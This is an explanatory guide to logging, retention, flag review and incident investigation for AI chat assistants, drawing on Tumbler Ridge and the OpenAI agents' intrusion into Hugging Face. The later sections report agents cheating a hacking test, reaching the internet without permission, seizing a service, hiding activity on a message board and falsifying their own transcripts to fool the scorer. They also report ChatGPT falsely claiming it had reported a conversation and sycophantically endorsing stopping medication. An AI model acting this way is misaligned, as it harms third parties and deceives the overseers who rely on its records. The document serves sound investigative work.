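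The totals can still expose someone if the groups are small. If only one pupil at a school uses the assistant, a single flag there identifies that pupil. The company can hide results for groups of fewer than, say, 20 users, but subtraction may reveal them anyway. If one report gives 41 flags for all schools and another gives 40 for every school except one, anyone can work out that the missing school had one flag. The minimum group size therefore also has to apply to the users counted in one report but not in another.

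Counts also include the classifier's mistakes. The rise from 200 to 450 could come from a new classifier, or from false alarms about a biology topic pupils studied that week. Staff would have to read some of the flagged conversations to find out, but a random sample of 50 would probably be enough to reveal an error that large.

### A sample retention table

The periods below would suit the homework company if its assistant is not a high-risk system. They are a starting point for discussion with a lawyer, who would also check the deadlines for filing lawsuits where the users live.

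| Record | Period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Full text of conversations without a flag | 90 days | Covers 85 of the 100 complaints in the invented example, with half as much text as 180 days |
| Scores, software versions, decisions and hashes | Two years, without the account code after 90 days if there is no flag | Shows trends and supports checks for tampering; a self-harm score linked to a child is nearly as sensitive as the text |
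| Flagged conversations, with text and scores | Two years from the last flag, or 90 days if a reviewer finds a false alarm | Serious complaints may arrive late |
| Conversations under legal hold | Until a lawyer ends the hold in writing, with a review every six months | Deletion could destroy evidence, and a hold that nobody reviews may outlast the case |

The shorter period for false alarms matters because most flags may be false. In the earlier example of a million conversations, 11,994 of the 12,448 flagged ones were harmless, and without the shorter period the company would keep the harmless ones for two years. The shorter period only works if reviewers read flagged conversations promptly. They also have to draw their random sample of unflagged conversations within 90 days, while the text still exists.

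When a reviewer confirms a flag, the company should extend the retention period for the user's other recent conversations too, since the cause may be in one of them. It could instead keep a short summary of these conversations, like OpenAI's safety summaries, but nobody could check the summary for errors once the conversations were deleted.

If the company later sells a version that marks pupils' work, that version will probably be high-risk, and from December 2027 the company will have to keep its logs for at least six months. The second row of the table already allows for this. The company would still need legal advice on whether keeping the scores and decisions without the text is enough. If it isn't, the 90 days in the first row would have to become six months.

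## Responding when a conversation is flagged

When the score of 0.81 at turn twelve flags the homework conversation, a reviewer has to decide what to do about a boy who may be starving himself. Most flags are false alarms, so the procedure has to be short enough to repeat many times a day:

1. Suspend deletion of the flagged conversation and all others linked to the account. Software can do this automatically and lift the suspension if the reviewer finds a false alarm. If another company supplies the model, ask it the same day to keep its copies, which it may otherwise delete within a month.
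2. Read the whole conversation from turn one, then the linked ones. Turn twelve shows that the boy wanted to hide his fasting, but only the earlier turns can show whether the assistant had suggested it.
3. Rate how severe the harm could be and, separately, how soon it could happen.
4. Choose an action, which may be to do nothing.
5. Record the decision, the reasons, the turns that support it, who made it and who disagreed.
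6. Set a date to look again, and name the person who will do it.

If someone may be in danger within the hour, the reviewer should act as soon as they have read enough to understand the danger, and complete the other steps afterwards.

Reviewers should rate severity and immediacy separately, because a severe danger may still leave time to think. A user who has stopped taking her tablets could come to serious harm, but probably over days or weeks, so the reviewer can ask a doctor before responding. If a user writes that he has just taken an overdose, there is no time for that. When the danger is to other people, reviewers usually look for a target, a means and a time. A user may have a plan without mentioning any of these, so the record should read "not mentioned" instead of "none".

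The date in step six matters because the decision depends on what the log contained that day. The boy's reviewer might read the new turns the next morning and again after a week, and check whether the flags have continued. If the company has closed an account, the reviewer should also check whether the user has opened another.

### What each action needs

An action that intrudes further into someone's life needs stronger evidence.

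| Action | Evidence it needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | A full reading that supports a harmless explanation, such as a novel or a history essay | The explanation was a cover |
| Changed model response | Signs of risk or poor replies by the assistant, even if the user's intention is unclear | The assistant refuses a harmless question |
| Account restriction | Messages from the user that clearly break a published rule | The user opens another account, or loses a source of help |
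| Notice to a trusted contact | Signs of serious danger to the user, and a contact the user chose (or a parent, for a child) | The contact is part of the problem |
| Referral to police | A credible danger of death or serious injury in the near future, and enough information to find the people involved | Police visit a harmless person |
| Notice to a regulator | Facts that meet a legal definition | The deadline passes while staff are still investigating |

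A company can combine these responses. The homework company could immediately make the assistant stop discussing fasting, then tell a parent that the boy may need help. Before contacting a parent, the reviewer should check the conversation for signs that the boy is afraid of his parents.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a similar process for violence. Software flags an account or conversation, and trained staff review the flagged text alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user (who can appeal) or pass the case on for a deeper investigation, which rates the risk against structured criteria that the post does not list. OpenAI notifies police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

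The company is also expanding the mildest type of action. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will share potentially dangerous information more cautiously when recent chats contain warning signs of violence. This caution requires little certainty about the user, because a mistaken refusal does very little harm to an innocent person.

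Police sometimes contact the company first, which then has to judge their evidence. Without valid legal process, OpenAI gives police user data only if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). In the second half of 2025, it received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one.

### Trusted Contact

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (May 2026) describes an optional feature that combines automated detection with human review. An adult user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept. If software detects that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that raises a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to contact that person and suggests how to start the conversation.

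A small team of trained people then reviews every case before a notice goes out, and OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a brief message by email, text or app saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way and asking them to check in. The message includes no details or transcript.

This division of work is sensible because software can scan conversations at any hour, while a trained reader is better at telling despair from a song lyric. Warning the user first also gives them a chance to make the call themselves. But reviewers see only the conversations the software flags, and the feature covers only self-harm by adults who signed up for it.

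OpenAI has published its one-hour target but not how often it meets that target. A company with a similar feature should log when the software detected the danger, when the user saw the warning, when a reviewer opened the case and when the notice went out. It should also record who the contact was then, because users can change or remove their contact at any time.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system had detected the account, and human reviewers found that it broke the rules but found no "credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for referring it to police.

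The evidence for what she had written is weaker. A Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, as summarised by Mint, said she had described gun violence over several days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that the lawsuits allege the system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning". Mother Jones, which also did not disclose its sources, wrote that she had asked about mass killings at a real location (CityNews' *‘Horrifying’* (2026)).

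The Journal's sources also said that employees saw a possible sign of real violence and wanted to alert police, but company leaders decided against it. The plaintiffs make the same allegation and say that two employees who reviewed the account considered the threat credible. O'Leary confirms in the letter that OpenAI considered a referral but does not mention a disagreement. The plaintiffs also claim that the decision was up to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved.

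On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and young brother at home, then five pupils and an education assistant at the local secondary school, before killing herself. Another 25 people were injured, according to WTOP News' *Families of Canada school shooting victims sue OpenAI* (2026). The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted its investigators after the attack, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI contacted RCMP about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account after attack* (2026). Once her name was public, OpenAI discovered she had used a second account, which its system for detecting banned users had missed.

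O'Leary's letter of 26 February lists changes OpenAI had made or would make. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to refer the case. She wrote that under these criteria OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular checks of its software's thresholds. Global News asked exactly when the new criteria had taken effect and got no answer.

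Seven families sued in April, soon after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting police. Teachers, pupils, the province and the school district also sued in September. In November, OpenAI asked a federal court in California to dismiss 41 suits, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). The company argued that it had no duty to warn police, since neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, and that the US constitution protects chatbot conversations as speech. British Columbia says that OpenAI's privacy policy already allowed it to share data with authorities to protect the public. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* points out that the policy permitted OpenAI to call the police but did not require it to.

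No court has yet decided whether OpenAI should have warned anyone. In the main ruling so far, on 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep the conversations sealed, finding that the company had not given specific, compelling reasons (CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026)). She allowed narrow redactions, including of conversations that involved "tactical advice and operational guidance" for making weapons. She also said a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to a user who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems. The parties still have to agree on redactions to the exhibit containing the full logs, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026).

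The RCMP said that every company it had asked for information had complied. British Columbia's attorney general, however, said that OpenAI had refused to share the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history with her government (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). The provincial privacy commissioner later ordered the company to produce records, and OpenAI is contesting the order in court (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

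### How often OpenAI goes to the police

The Journal's unnamed sources said OpenAI typically referred about 15 to 30 cases a year. In summer 2025, staff met to discuss around ten cases and work out when to refer. Investigators wanted far more referrals, while the legal team argued for more privacy. According to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*, Brian Fishman, an OpenAI policy head, later told a British public inquiry that legal experts make these judgement calls.

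OpenAI says it made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. If that figure and the Journal's are both right and count the same thing, the annual rate has risen to at least 800, roughly 27 to 53 times the old rate. But Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline. The company also gave no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how many referrals involved a real danger.

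OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). The report would be most useful if it included what police found, because a rise in referrals to police could mean better detection or more visits to harmless people.

### The case for and against more referrals

The Tumbler Ridge attack is the strongest argument for referring more cases to police. According to the Journal, people trained to recognise danger recognised it eight months before the attack. Nobody can know whether a police visit in June would have prevented it, but without a referral, police could not act on the warning.

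In another case, a referral worked. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), citing USA Today, reports that OpenAI told the FBI about a Florida man who had described to ChatGPT plans to rape and murder his former girlfriend. Police checked that she was safe and arrested him in May. He had also been harassing her directly, so police had evidence besides the chats. In August he pleaded guilty to charges that included making written death threats, and received eight years' probation.

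The officer who read the man's chats saw rehearsal and planning in them. But the file contained only the man's messages, so the officer couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had challenged or encouraged him. A company that refers a case should include both sides of the relevant turns, as far as the law allows.

The argument against referring people to the police is that most people who write about violence will never hurt anyone. As with flags, real cases are so rare that even careful reviewers would probably refer many harmless people for each dangerous one. OpenAI itself has noted that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family. Such a visit could be dangerous for someone already in a mental health crisis.

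Police referrals also affect people whom police never visit. Someone with frightening, unwanted thoughts of hurting a relative may stop mentioning them to a chatbot or anyone else. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) warns that low reporting thresholds would encourage companies to watch their users more closely, and that the same standard would presumably extend to emails and text messages. He would instead require companies to publish their criteria and the number of people they report, and judge them on whether they follow their own process.

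That would make decisions easier to check, but a company can follow its process and still have the wrong threshold. OpenAI says the Tumbler Ridge account fell below its threshold in June 2025, and it has since changed the criteria. Geist answers that the government could set uniform requirements if companies' standards prove too strict.

A Texas teenager's case shows how hard it is to choose a threshold for reporting a user. According to the Journal's sources, he spent hours role-playing a shooting at his school with ChatGPT and uploaded a map of the building and photos of himself with a gun. OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact police, and employees know of no violence by him since. Many people would still want his school warned, because OpenAI couldn't know at the time whether he would attack.

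The dispute over how high to set the threshold for referral depends largely on what follows a referral. A needless visit from armed officers would do far more harm than a needless call from a crisis worker, so a high threshold is easier to defend when referrals go to the police. A company can avoid some of this harm by setting a lower threshold for review by a clinician than for referral to the police.

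### What the log could not decide

O'Leary stated that OpenAI would now refer the account. By February 2026, OpenAI had changed its criteria for judging the same messages from June 2025. Even with a better log, OpenAI would still have had to choose those criteria itself.

A good log would still have helped the people who disagreed. They could have seen whether the violent conversations were becoming more frequent, how ChatGPT had replied, and whether the user had moved from fiction to real places, though not whether she had a gun or meant what she wrote. OpenAI's lawyers stress that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, but a user can leave out the target, and OpenAI's revised criteria allow for this.

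The size of the log is unclear. The province and the school district count more than 29,000 messages. The difference may come from ChatGPT's replies or from the second account, but Infobae does not explain it. A decision record that cites a message count should specify which accounts the count covers and whether it includes replies.

Old logs can also help a company apply new criteria to conversations it has already flagged. Canada's AI minister asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). OpenAI did not specifically confirm to BetaKit that it would (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*). A company can do this only if it still has the text of the messages, and the reviewers' original reasons would show which cases had been close.

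### Reporting duties with a deadline

CIPPIC, a Canadian law clinic, argues that lawmakers have left a gap by not specifying what AI companies must do when they detect alarming behaviour. Several laws elsewhere require reports or a prompt response, though few flagged conversations would trigger a report to a regulator.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | In force | What the log must supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
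| California SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model, such as a loss of control that injures someone | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is an imminent risk | 1 January 2026 | Time of discovery, model version, what the model did |
| New York RAISE Act | A safety incident at a large frontier developer | 72 hours after the developer determines that one occurred | 1 January 2027 | The same, with the time and basis of that conclusion |
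| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A "serious incident" with a high-risk system, such as a death or serious harm to health | 15 days after the provider becomes aware; 10 for a death; two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | In practice, probably 2 December 2027 for most systems | Evidence that links the system's output to the harm |
| California SB 243, on companion chatbots | A user expresses suicidal thoughts | Referral to a crisis service in the conversation; a yearly count to the state | 1 January 2026; yearly counts from 1 July 2027 | Number of crisis referrals, without personal details |
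| New York's AI companion law | A user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Referral to a crisis service in the conversation | 5 November 2025 | Proof that the referral reached the screen |

The Californian and New York frontier model laws apply to companies that develop the most powerful models, so they would not cover the homework company. They also address much larger dangers. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage, so a shooting like the one in Tumbler Ridge would probably not qualify.

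Article 73 could apply to the homework company if it sold a high-risk version of its assistant. The AI Omnibus postponed the rules that define high-risk systems, which are the only systems the article covers, but did not postpone the article itself. A lawyer should check the current text of all these laws, since New York and the EU have both amended theirs.

A reporting deadline may run from different moments, so the log needs to record more than one time. Suppose software flags a conversation at 18:00 on Friday, a reviewer opens it at 09:00 on Monday, and the team decides at 15:00 on Wednesday that it was a reportable incident. A 72-hour deadline expires on Thursday morning if it runs from when the reviewer opened the conversation, or on Saturday afternoon if it runs from the team's decision. A company that recorded only the final decision would struggle to show that it had reported on time.

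Staff may have to report before they understand what happened. Article 73 allows the provider to submit an incomplete report and complete it later. It also requires the provider to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. If a reviewer wants to fix the system prompt at once to protect other users, the company should therefore save a working copy of the old version and get legal advice before making the change.

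## Reconstructing how an incident developed

After a reviewer has rated the danger and acted on it, someone must find out how the conversation went wrong. This takes longer than the first response, and the findings may determine who gets the blame and what the company changes. The investigator should therefore write an account that someone uninvolved could check against the records.

The score in the conversation about the tablets peaked at turn 7, after the woman had already stopped taking them. An investigator who focuses on that turn will miss a more important reply at turn 4.

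### Fixing the scope and copying the records

An investigation needs a written scope that states the question, the dates, accounts and systems covered, and who set these limits. In the tablets case, the question could be how the assistant came to support a user in stopping a prescribed medicine. "Why did the assistant write the note to the sister?" would be a poor question, because turn 8 seems to answer it. The scope may have to grow as evidence comes in. If the investigator dates and explains every change, readers can tell whether someone narrowed the question to avoid an awkward answer.

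The investigator then copies the records, secures the originals and works on the copy. This is urgent because the supplier may delete its copy of turn 2 on 10 October, eight days after the sister's complaint.

The investigator should also check that the copy's turns run from 1 to 8 without a gap, that its hash chain is intact and matches the hash stored outside the company, and that its token counts agree with the supplier's. If a check fails, the report should mention it even when the cause looks innocent.

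### Building one timeline

The conversation log, the complaint and the history of software changes each cover part of what happened. The investigator merges them into one timeline, in one time zone, with a source for every line. Part of it might look like this:

| Time (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August | The supplier releases the model version used in all eight turns | Change history |
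| 10 September, 19:40 | Turn 2: the assistant agrees that the tablets are probably the cause | Log |
| 13 September, 20:15 | Turn 4: it agrees that she knows her own body best | Log |
| Night of 13 September | She skips a dose | Her own message at turn 5 |
| 14 September, 07:52 | Turn 5: it calls this a good sign | Log |
| 17 September, 18:30 | Turn 7: she has stopped; the score of 0.45 raises no flag | Log |
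| 2 October | Her sister complains | Complaint 311 |

The skipped dose has the weakest support, since the log shows only that she reported it, but its position in the timeline still matters. If the investigator entered it at 07:52, when she mentioned it, it would appear next to the reply that praised it. Using the time she gave for the dose places it a few hours after the reply at turn 4.

The timeline should record events without interpreting them. For example, it can include "The assistant agrees that she knows her own body best" but not "The assistant undermines her doctor," which is a conclusion the investigator has to argue for.

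### Marking the onset turn

The onset turn is the turn where, in hindsight, the conversation began to go wrong. To avoid choosing it by feel, the investigator can first write down what will count as the onset, which here might be the first reply that supports acting against a prescription without medical advice.

Turn 4 meets the criterion because the assistant first endorses stopping there, though only by implication. The woman writes that she felt more like herself before the prescription, and the assistant agrees that she knows her own body best. A reviewer could argue for turn 2, where the assistant blames the tablets, but a person can believe that and still ring the doctor. A stricter reviewer might choose turn 5, where the assistant praises a skipped dose. Two people should mark the turn separately, without seeing the scores, and the report should give the alternatives as well as the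 chosen turn.

Turn 4 scored only 0.25, but the company would make a different fix if it started from that turn instead of turn 7. It would make the assistant suggest a doctor or pharmacist as soon as someone doubts a prescription, which might have helped the woman in time. Starting from turn 7, it would improve how the assistant answers people who have already stopped their medicine.

Nobody reading turn 4 on 13 September could have known what would follow, so the choice of that turn doesn't mean that a reviewer should have stepped in then.

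### Linked conversations and rival explanations

The investigator next checks other conversations, starting with those from the same account. If the assistant had told the woman in August to ask her pharmacist about side effects, its reply at turn 2 would be a change in behaviour, and something must have caused it. A search of other accounts can then show whether the assistant treated other patients the same way.

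At this stage the investigator probably has a favourite explanation. A good way to test it is to list the others and work out what else would be true if each were right (the figures are invented):

| Explanation | What else should be true | What the investigator finds |
|---|---|---|
| The model had lost the earlier turns | They are missing from its input | They are all there |
| A new system prompt made the assistant too encouraging | It agreed less often under the old prompt | It agreed in 14 of 50 similar conversations under the old prompt and 31 of 50 under the new one |
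| The supplier's new model was more agreeable | It agreed less often before 20 August | The same figures, because the new prompt went live on the same day |
| The woman had already decided to stop | Earlier messages mention stopping | None do, and at turn 1 she blames stress |

The investigator can rule out the first explanation and has some evidence against the last. The other two remain because the prompt and the model changed together, so either or both could explain the rise from 14 to 31. The investigator would be guessing if they blamed the prompt just because the company had recently rewritten it.

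The report should state how confident the investigator is in each finding. It is certain that at turn 4 the assistant endorsed stopping, and likely that a change made on 20 August contributed. It is unknown whether the woman would have stopped anyway. The report should also list what the investigator could not see, such as her phone calls with her sister.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

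Investigators had to apply much the same method on a far larger scale in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model exploits software flaws, and were looking for ways to cheat. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside researchers each published a reconstruction.

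Hugging Face began with the intruder's actions and did not know whose model was behind them. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face's later *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* put the total at 17,613 actions, grouped into about 6,280 clusters. One person spending a minute on each cluster would need about 105 hours to read them all.

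SC Media's *Dead drops in public* reports that the record of the agents' actions came from Hugging Face's own logs and from logs the agents had left on an outside machine. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), but Hugging Face found that the failures together had gradually made further progress possible. A timeline of only the successful actions would therefore hide how the agents progressed.

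The two companies discovered their connection by matching records. According to OpenAI's technical report, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, lists this under 16 July, which shows why dates need checking against the first-hand source. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and reported them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials in response to its own breach, and had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. Identifiers like these are much stronger evidence of a link than similar dates or behaviour.

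### The earlier alerts

OpenAI had received warnings before 19 July. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and to a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal service, responders found that the agents had taken control of it. The responders shut it down, and OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July with new restrictions. The activity that led to the break-in began on 8 July.

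The responders on 27 June therefore knew about the board. But OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise that it existed or what it meant during the repairs on 5 and 6 July. With a shared timeline, someone could have seen that agents in the same test, using the same service, had caused two alerts in just over a week. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

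These alerts stand out to an investigator who already knows what they led to. To judge the staff fairly, the investigator also needs to know how many similar alerts were not followed by an incident. The May and June observations deserved attention however many false alarms there were, because they involved agents doing things their operators had not authorised.

### How METR tested its own evidence

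The outside researchers came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Three of them spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, and on a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 used the board and about 700 joined the attack.

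The team did not have most of this evidence at first. OpenAI initially supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which its staff had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the team took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen messages concerned Hugging Face, and the team could identify who had written only three. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity. It then provided a much larger set, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board.

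With the larger set, the team traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them and six more to a probable author. METR concludes that the agents in its data wrote well over 95 per cent of the messages. The sample alone does not quite support that figure, since 99 successes in 100 are compatible with a true share of about 95 per cent. The transcripts had gaps, so METR estimates that they cover a little over 90 per cent of the activity.

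An investigator can easily copy this check by taking random items from one record and looking for them in another. The share found is an estimate of how complete the second record is.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The team looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and spread the steps in between evenly. If an agent saw 14:00 and then 14:20 ten steps later, the fourth step gets 14:08:

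14:00 + (4/10) × 20 minutes = 14:08

To test the method, the team hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to be close together, so the test is weak evidence of accuracy over long stretches without one. As a further check, OpenAI supplied exact times for 20 actions. Where the team had estimated the time, the estimate was accurate to within a few minutes.

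The reconstructions begin on different days because they differ in scope. Hugging Face's starts on 9 July, nearly all of METR's evidence dates from 7 July or later, and OpenAI's list of key events goes back to 20 April, when an agent first left a file on the service that later became a message board.

### Falsified transcripts

Some agents had altered their own records. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total, METR found clear evidence that the entry for an action did not match what the agent had done or received. The agents were trying to mislead the automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts.

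All the alterations that METR found were small and obvious tests, so they did not overturn the main findings. However, METR can't rule out that it missed more skilful falsification, which would be harder to see. An early search for deception missed the altered entries, and the later search missed at least one case that the team already knew about, so METR expects the true share to be somewhat above 7 per cent. It considers large, invisible changes unlikely because it found no cases between a crude test and a perfect forgery, which it would expect to see if such changes were happening.

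The copy of the message board may also be incomplete or altered, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control to delete or edit messages. METR saw no successful deletion and thinks important changes are unlikely. An earlier copy would have removed much of the doubt.

OpenAI's report appears to conflict with METR's. OpenAI acknowledges that models sometimes tried to tamper with their outputs or logs, but says no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. The graders and monitors may use a different record from the one METR received, or the two organizations may differ on what counts as affecting the logs. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check it. Until someone compares the two sets of records, an investigator should rely on METR's more specific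 finding and treat the transcripts as evidence that needs corroboration.

### Using a model to read the records

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the team had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. It searched every transcript 12 times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. For each passage it selected, the model explained the context and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Other copies of the model then read the top-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, and wrote summaries. The researchers also read selected passages themselves, along with some random ones.

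The model made serious mistakes. It left a large amount of data out of a draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Its search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten results, of which only three to six were real. In another case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked a second copy of the model to review the case, it suggested that the first had overstated the problem.

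The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, so the researchers could not check everything. Their firmest checks were on things they could count, such as traced messages and known times. METR acknowledges that it largely had to trust the model's summaries of agents' motives. An investigator should likewise treat a model's account of why something happened as less certain than details that can be counted, and read the original passage before repeating that account.

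Safety filters can also stop a model from reading the records. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, which refused because the logs were full of attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model it ran on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company. METR had similar trouble until OpenAI gave it access without the filters. A company should therefore choose a model for this work before an incident and test it on a log that contains attack commands.

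### How independent the outside investigation was

OpenAI set the limits of METR's investigation. The period it covered, 26 June to 13 July, left out the first message boards in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The agreed questions excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate, and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. A sceptic could reasonably say that OpenAI kept the most embarrassing questions for itself. In METR's defence, six of its seven questions closely resemble ones it had published as suitable for such an investigation, and it states the exclusions plainly. OpenAI covers several of the missing subjects in its own report. It engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but they were working for OpenAI.

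OpenAI's control over access is a weaker objection to the report than it first appears. OpenAI chose the transcripts, could remove non-public information from the report, and limited the team to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. But the team found gaps in the first selection and eventually received a nearly complete set. It also states that the removals did not affect its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. OpenAI paid no fee, though it provided about $400,000 worth of computing for the analysis. METR does admit that it worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of its decisions about wording and redaction.

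The choice of GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to defend. About 5 per cent of the agents involved were copies of this model, so METR was asking it to judge its own conduct and that of its collaborators. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but isn't confident that it would have caught them. METR replies that people could not have read the material in the time available, which justifies using a model but not relying on one from the company under investigation. The researchers could have had another developer's model reread a sample of the transcripts, then checked the passages where the two models disagreed.

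Outsiders later found evidence that was already public. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reconstructs more than 80,000 pieces of the agents' code from links the agents had left on the web. Hugging Face confirmed that the material matched its own findings, but it had not known about the list of links, even though the list had been public for over two months. SC Media's collection is much narrower, covering about eight and a half hours of a campaign that lasted around 108 hours. The article states this clearly, so readers can judge how far to generalise from it.

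### Reviewing older records

An incident often gives investigators a reason to reopen records that nobody had found suspicious. OpenAI reviewed millions of earlier runs and found that agents had occasionally improvised ways to communicate during training, and that the more serious cases became more common as one training run continued. It also reports that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI improved the monitoring after studying the same incident. The result would be more informative with a count of the harmless runs that the monitoring would also have stopped.

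Anthropic made a similar discovery in July 2026. It disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during wrongly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. A company that deleted its test records after 90 days would by then have had nothing from April to review, since even 30 April was 91 days earlier. This is a good reason to keep records of agents under test for longer than records of ordinary chats.

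An outsider can also rescore a conversation if the user provides the transcript. Allan Brooks, a Canadian, spent three weeks in May 2025 talking to ChatGPT and came to believe he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. The transcript is more than a million words long. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, applied classifiers that OpenAI had helped develop to a sample of 200 messages and published the results in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). The classifiers marked more than 85 per cent of ChatGPT's messages in the sample as showing unwavering agreement with Brooks, and more than 90 per cent as affirming that he was special.

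OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had released those classifiers in March, two months before the conversation, so tools to detect the pattern already existed. However, Adler's figures come from one conversation, and an operator would also need to know how often the classifiers flag harmless conversations.

In the transcript, ChatGPT also told Brooks that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI for review, but it had no way to do so. An investigator who took this claim at face value would wrongly list the report as an event in the timeline.

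### Replaying a conversation from a chosen turn

A timeline can show that the woman skipped a dose after the assistant's reply at turn 4, and that the assistant then praised her for it. Replay can test whether that reply made the praise more likely. The investigator takes the stored input for turn 5, changes only the turn 4 reply, and compares the same model's answers to the changed and original inputs. SIM-VAIL did something similar by rewriting chatbots' replies.

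Suppose the investigator runs each version 50 times, with these invented results:

| Reply at turn 4 | Answers at turn 5 that approve of the skipped dose |
|---|---|
| Original: she knows her own body best | 41 of 50 (82%) |
| Changed: she should ask her doctor before changing anything | 17 of 50 (34%) |

The difference is 48 percentage points. With 50 runs of each, the true difference is probably between about 31 and 65 points, so the original reply clearly made approval more likely. The model still approved in a third of the runs without that reply, so it was not the whole cause.

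The same approach could separate the effects of the two changes made on 20 August. The investigator would run turn 4 with the new model and the old prompt, then with the old model and the new prompt, and see which combination reproduced the agreement.

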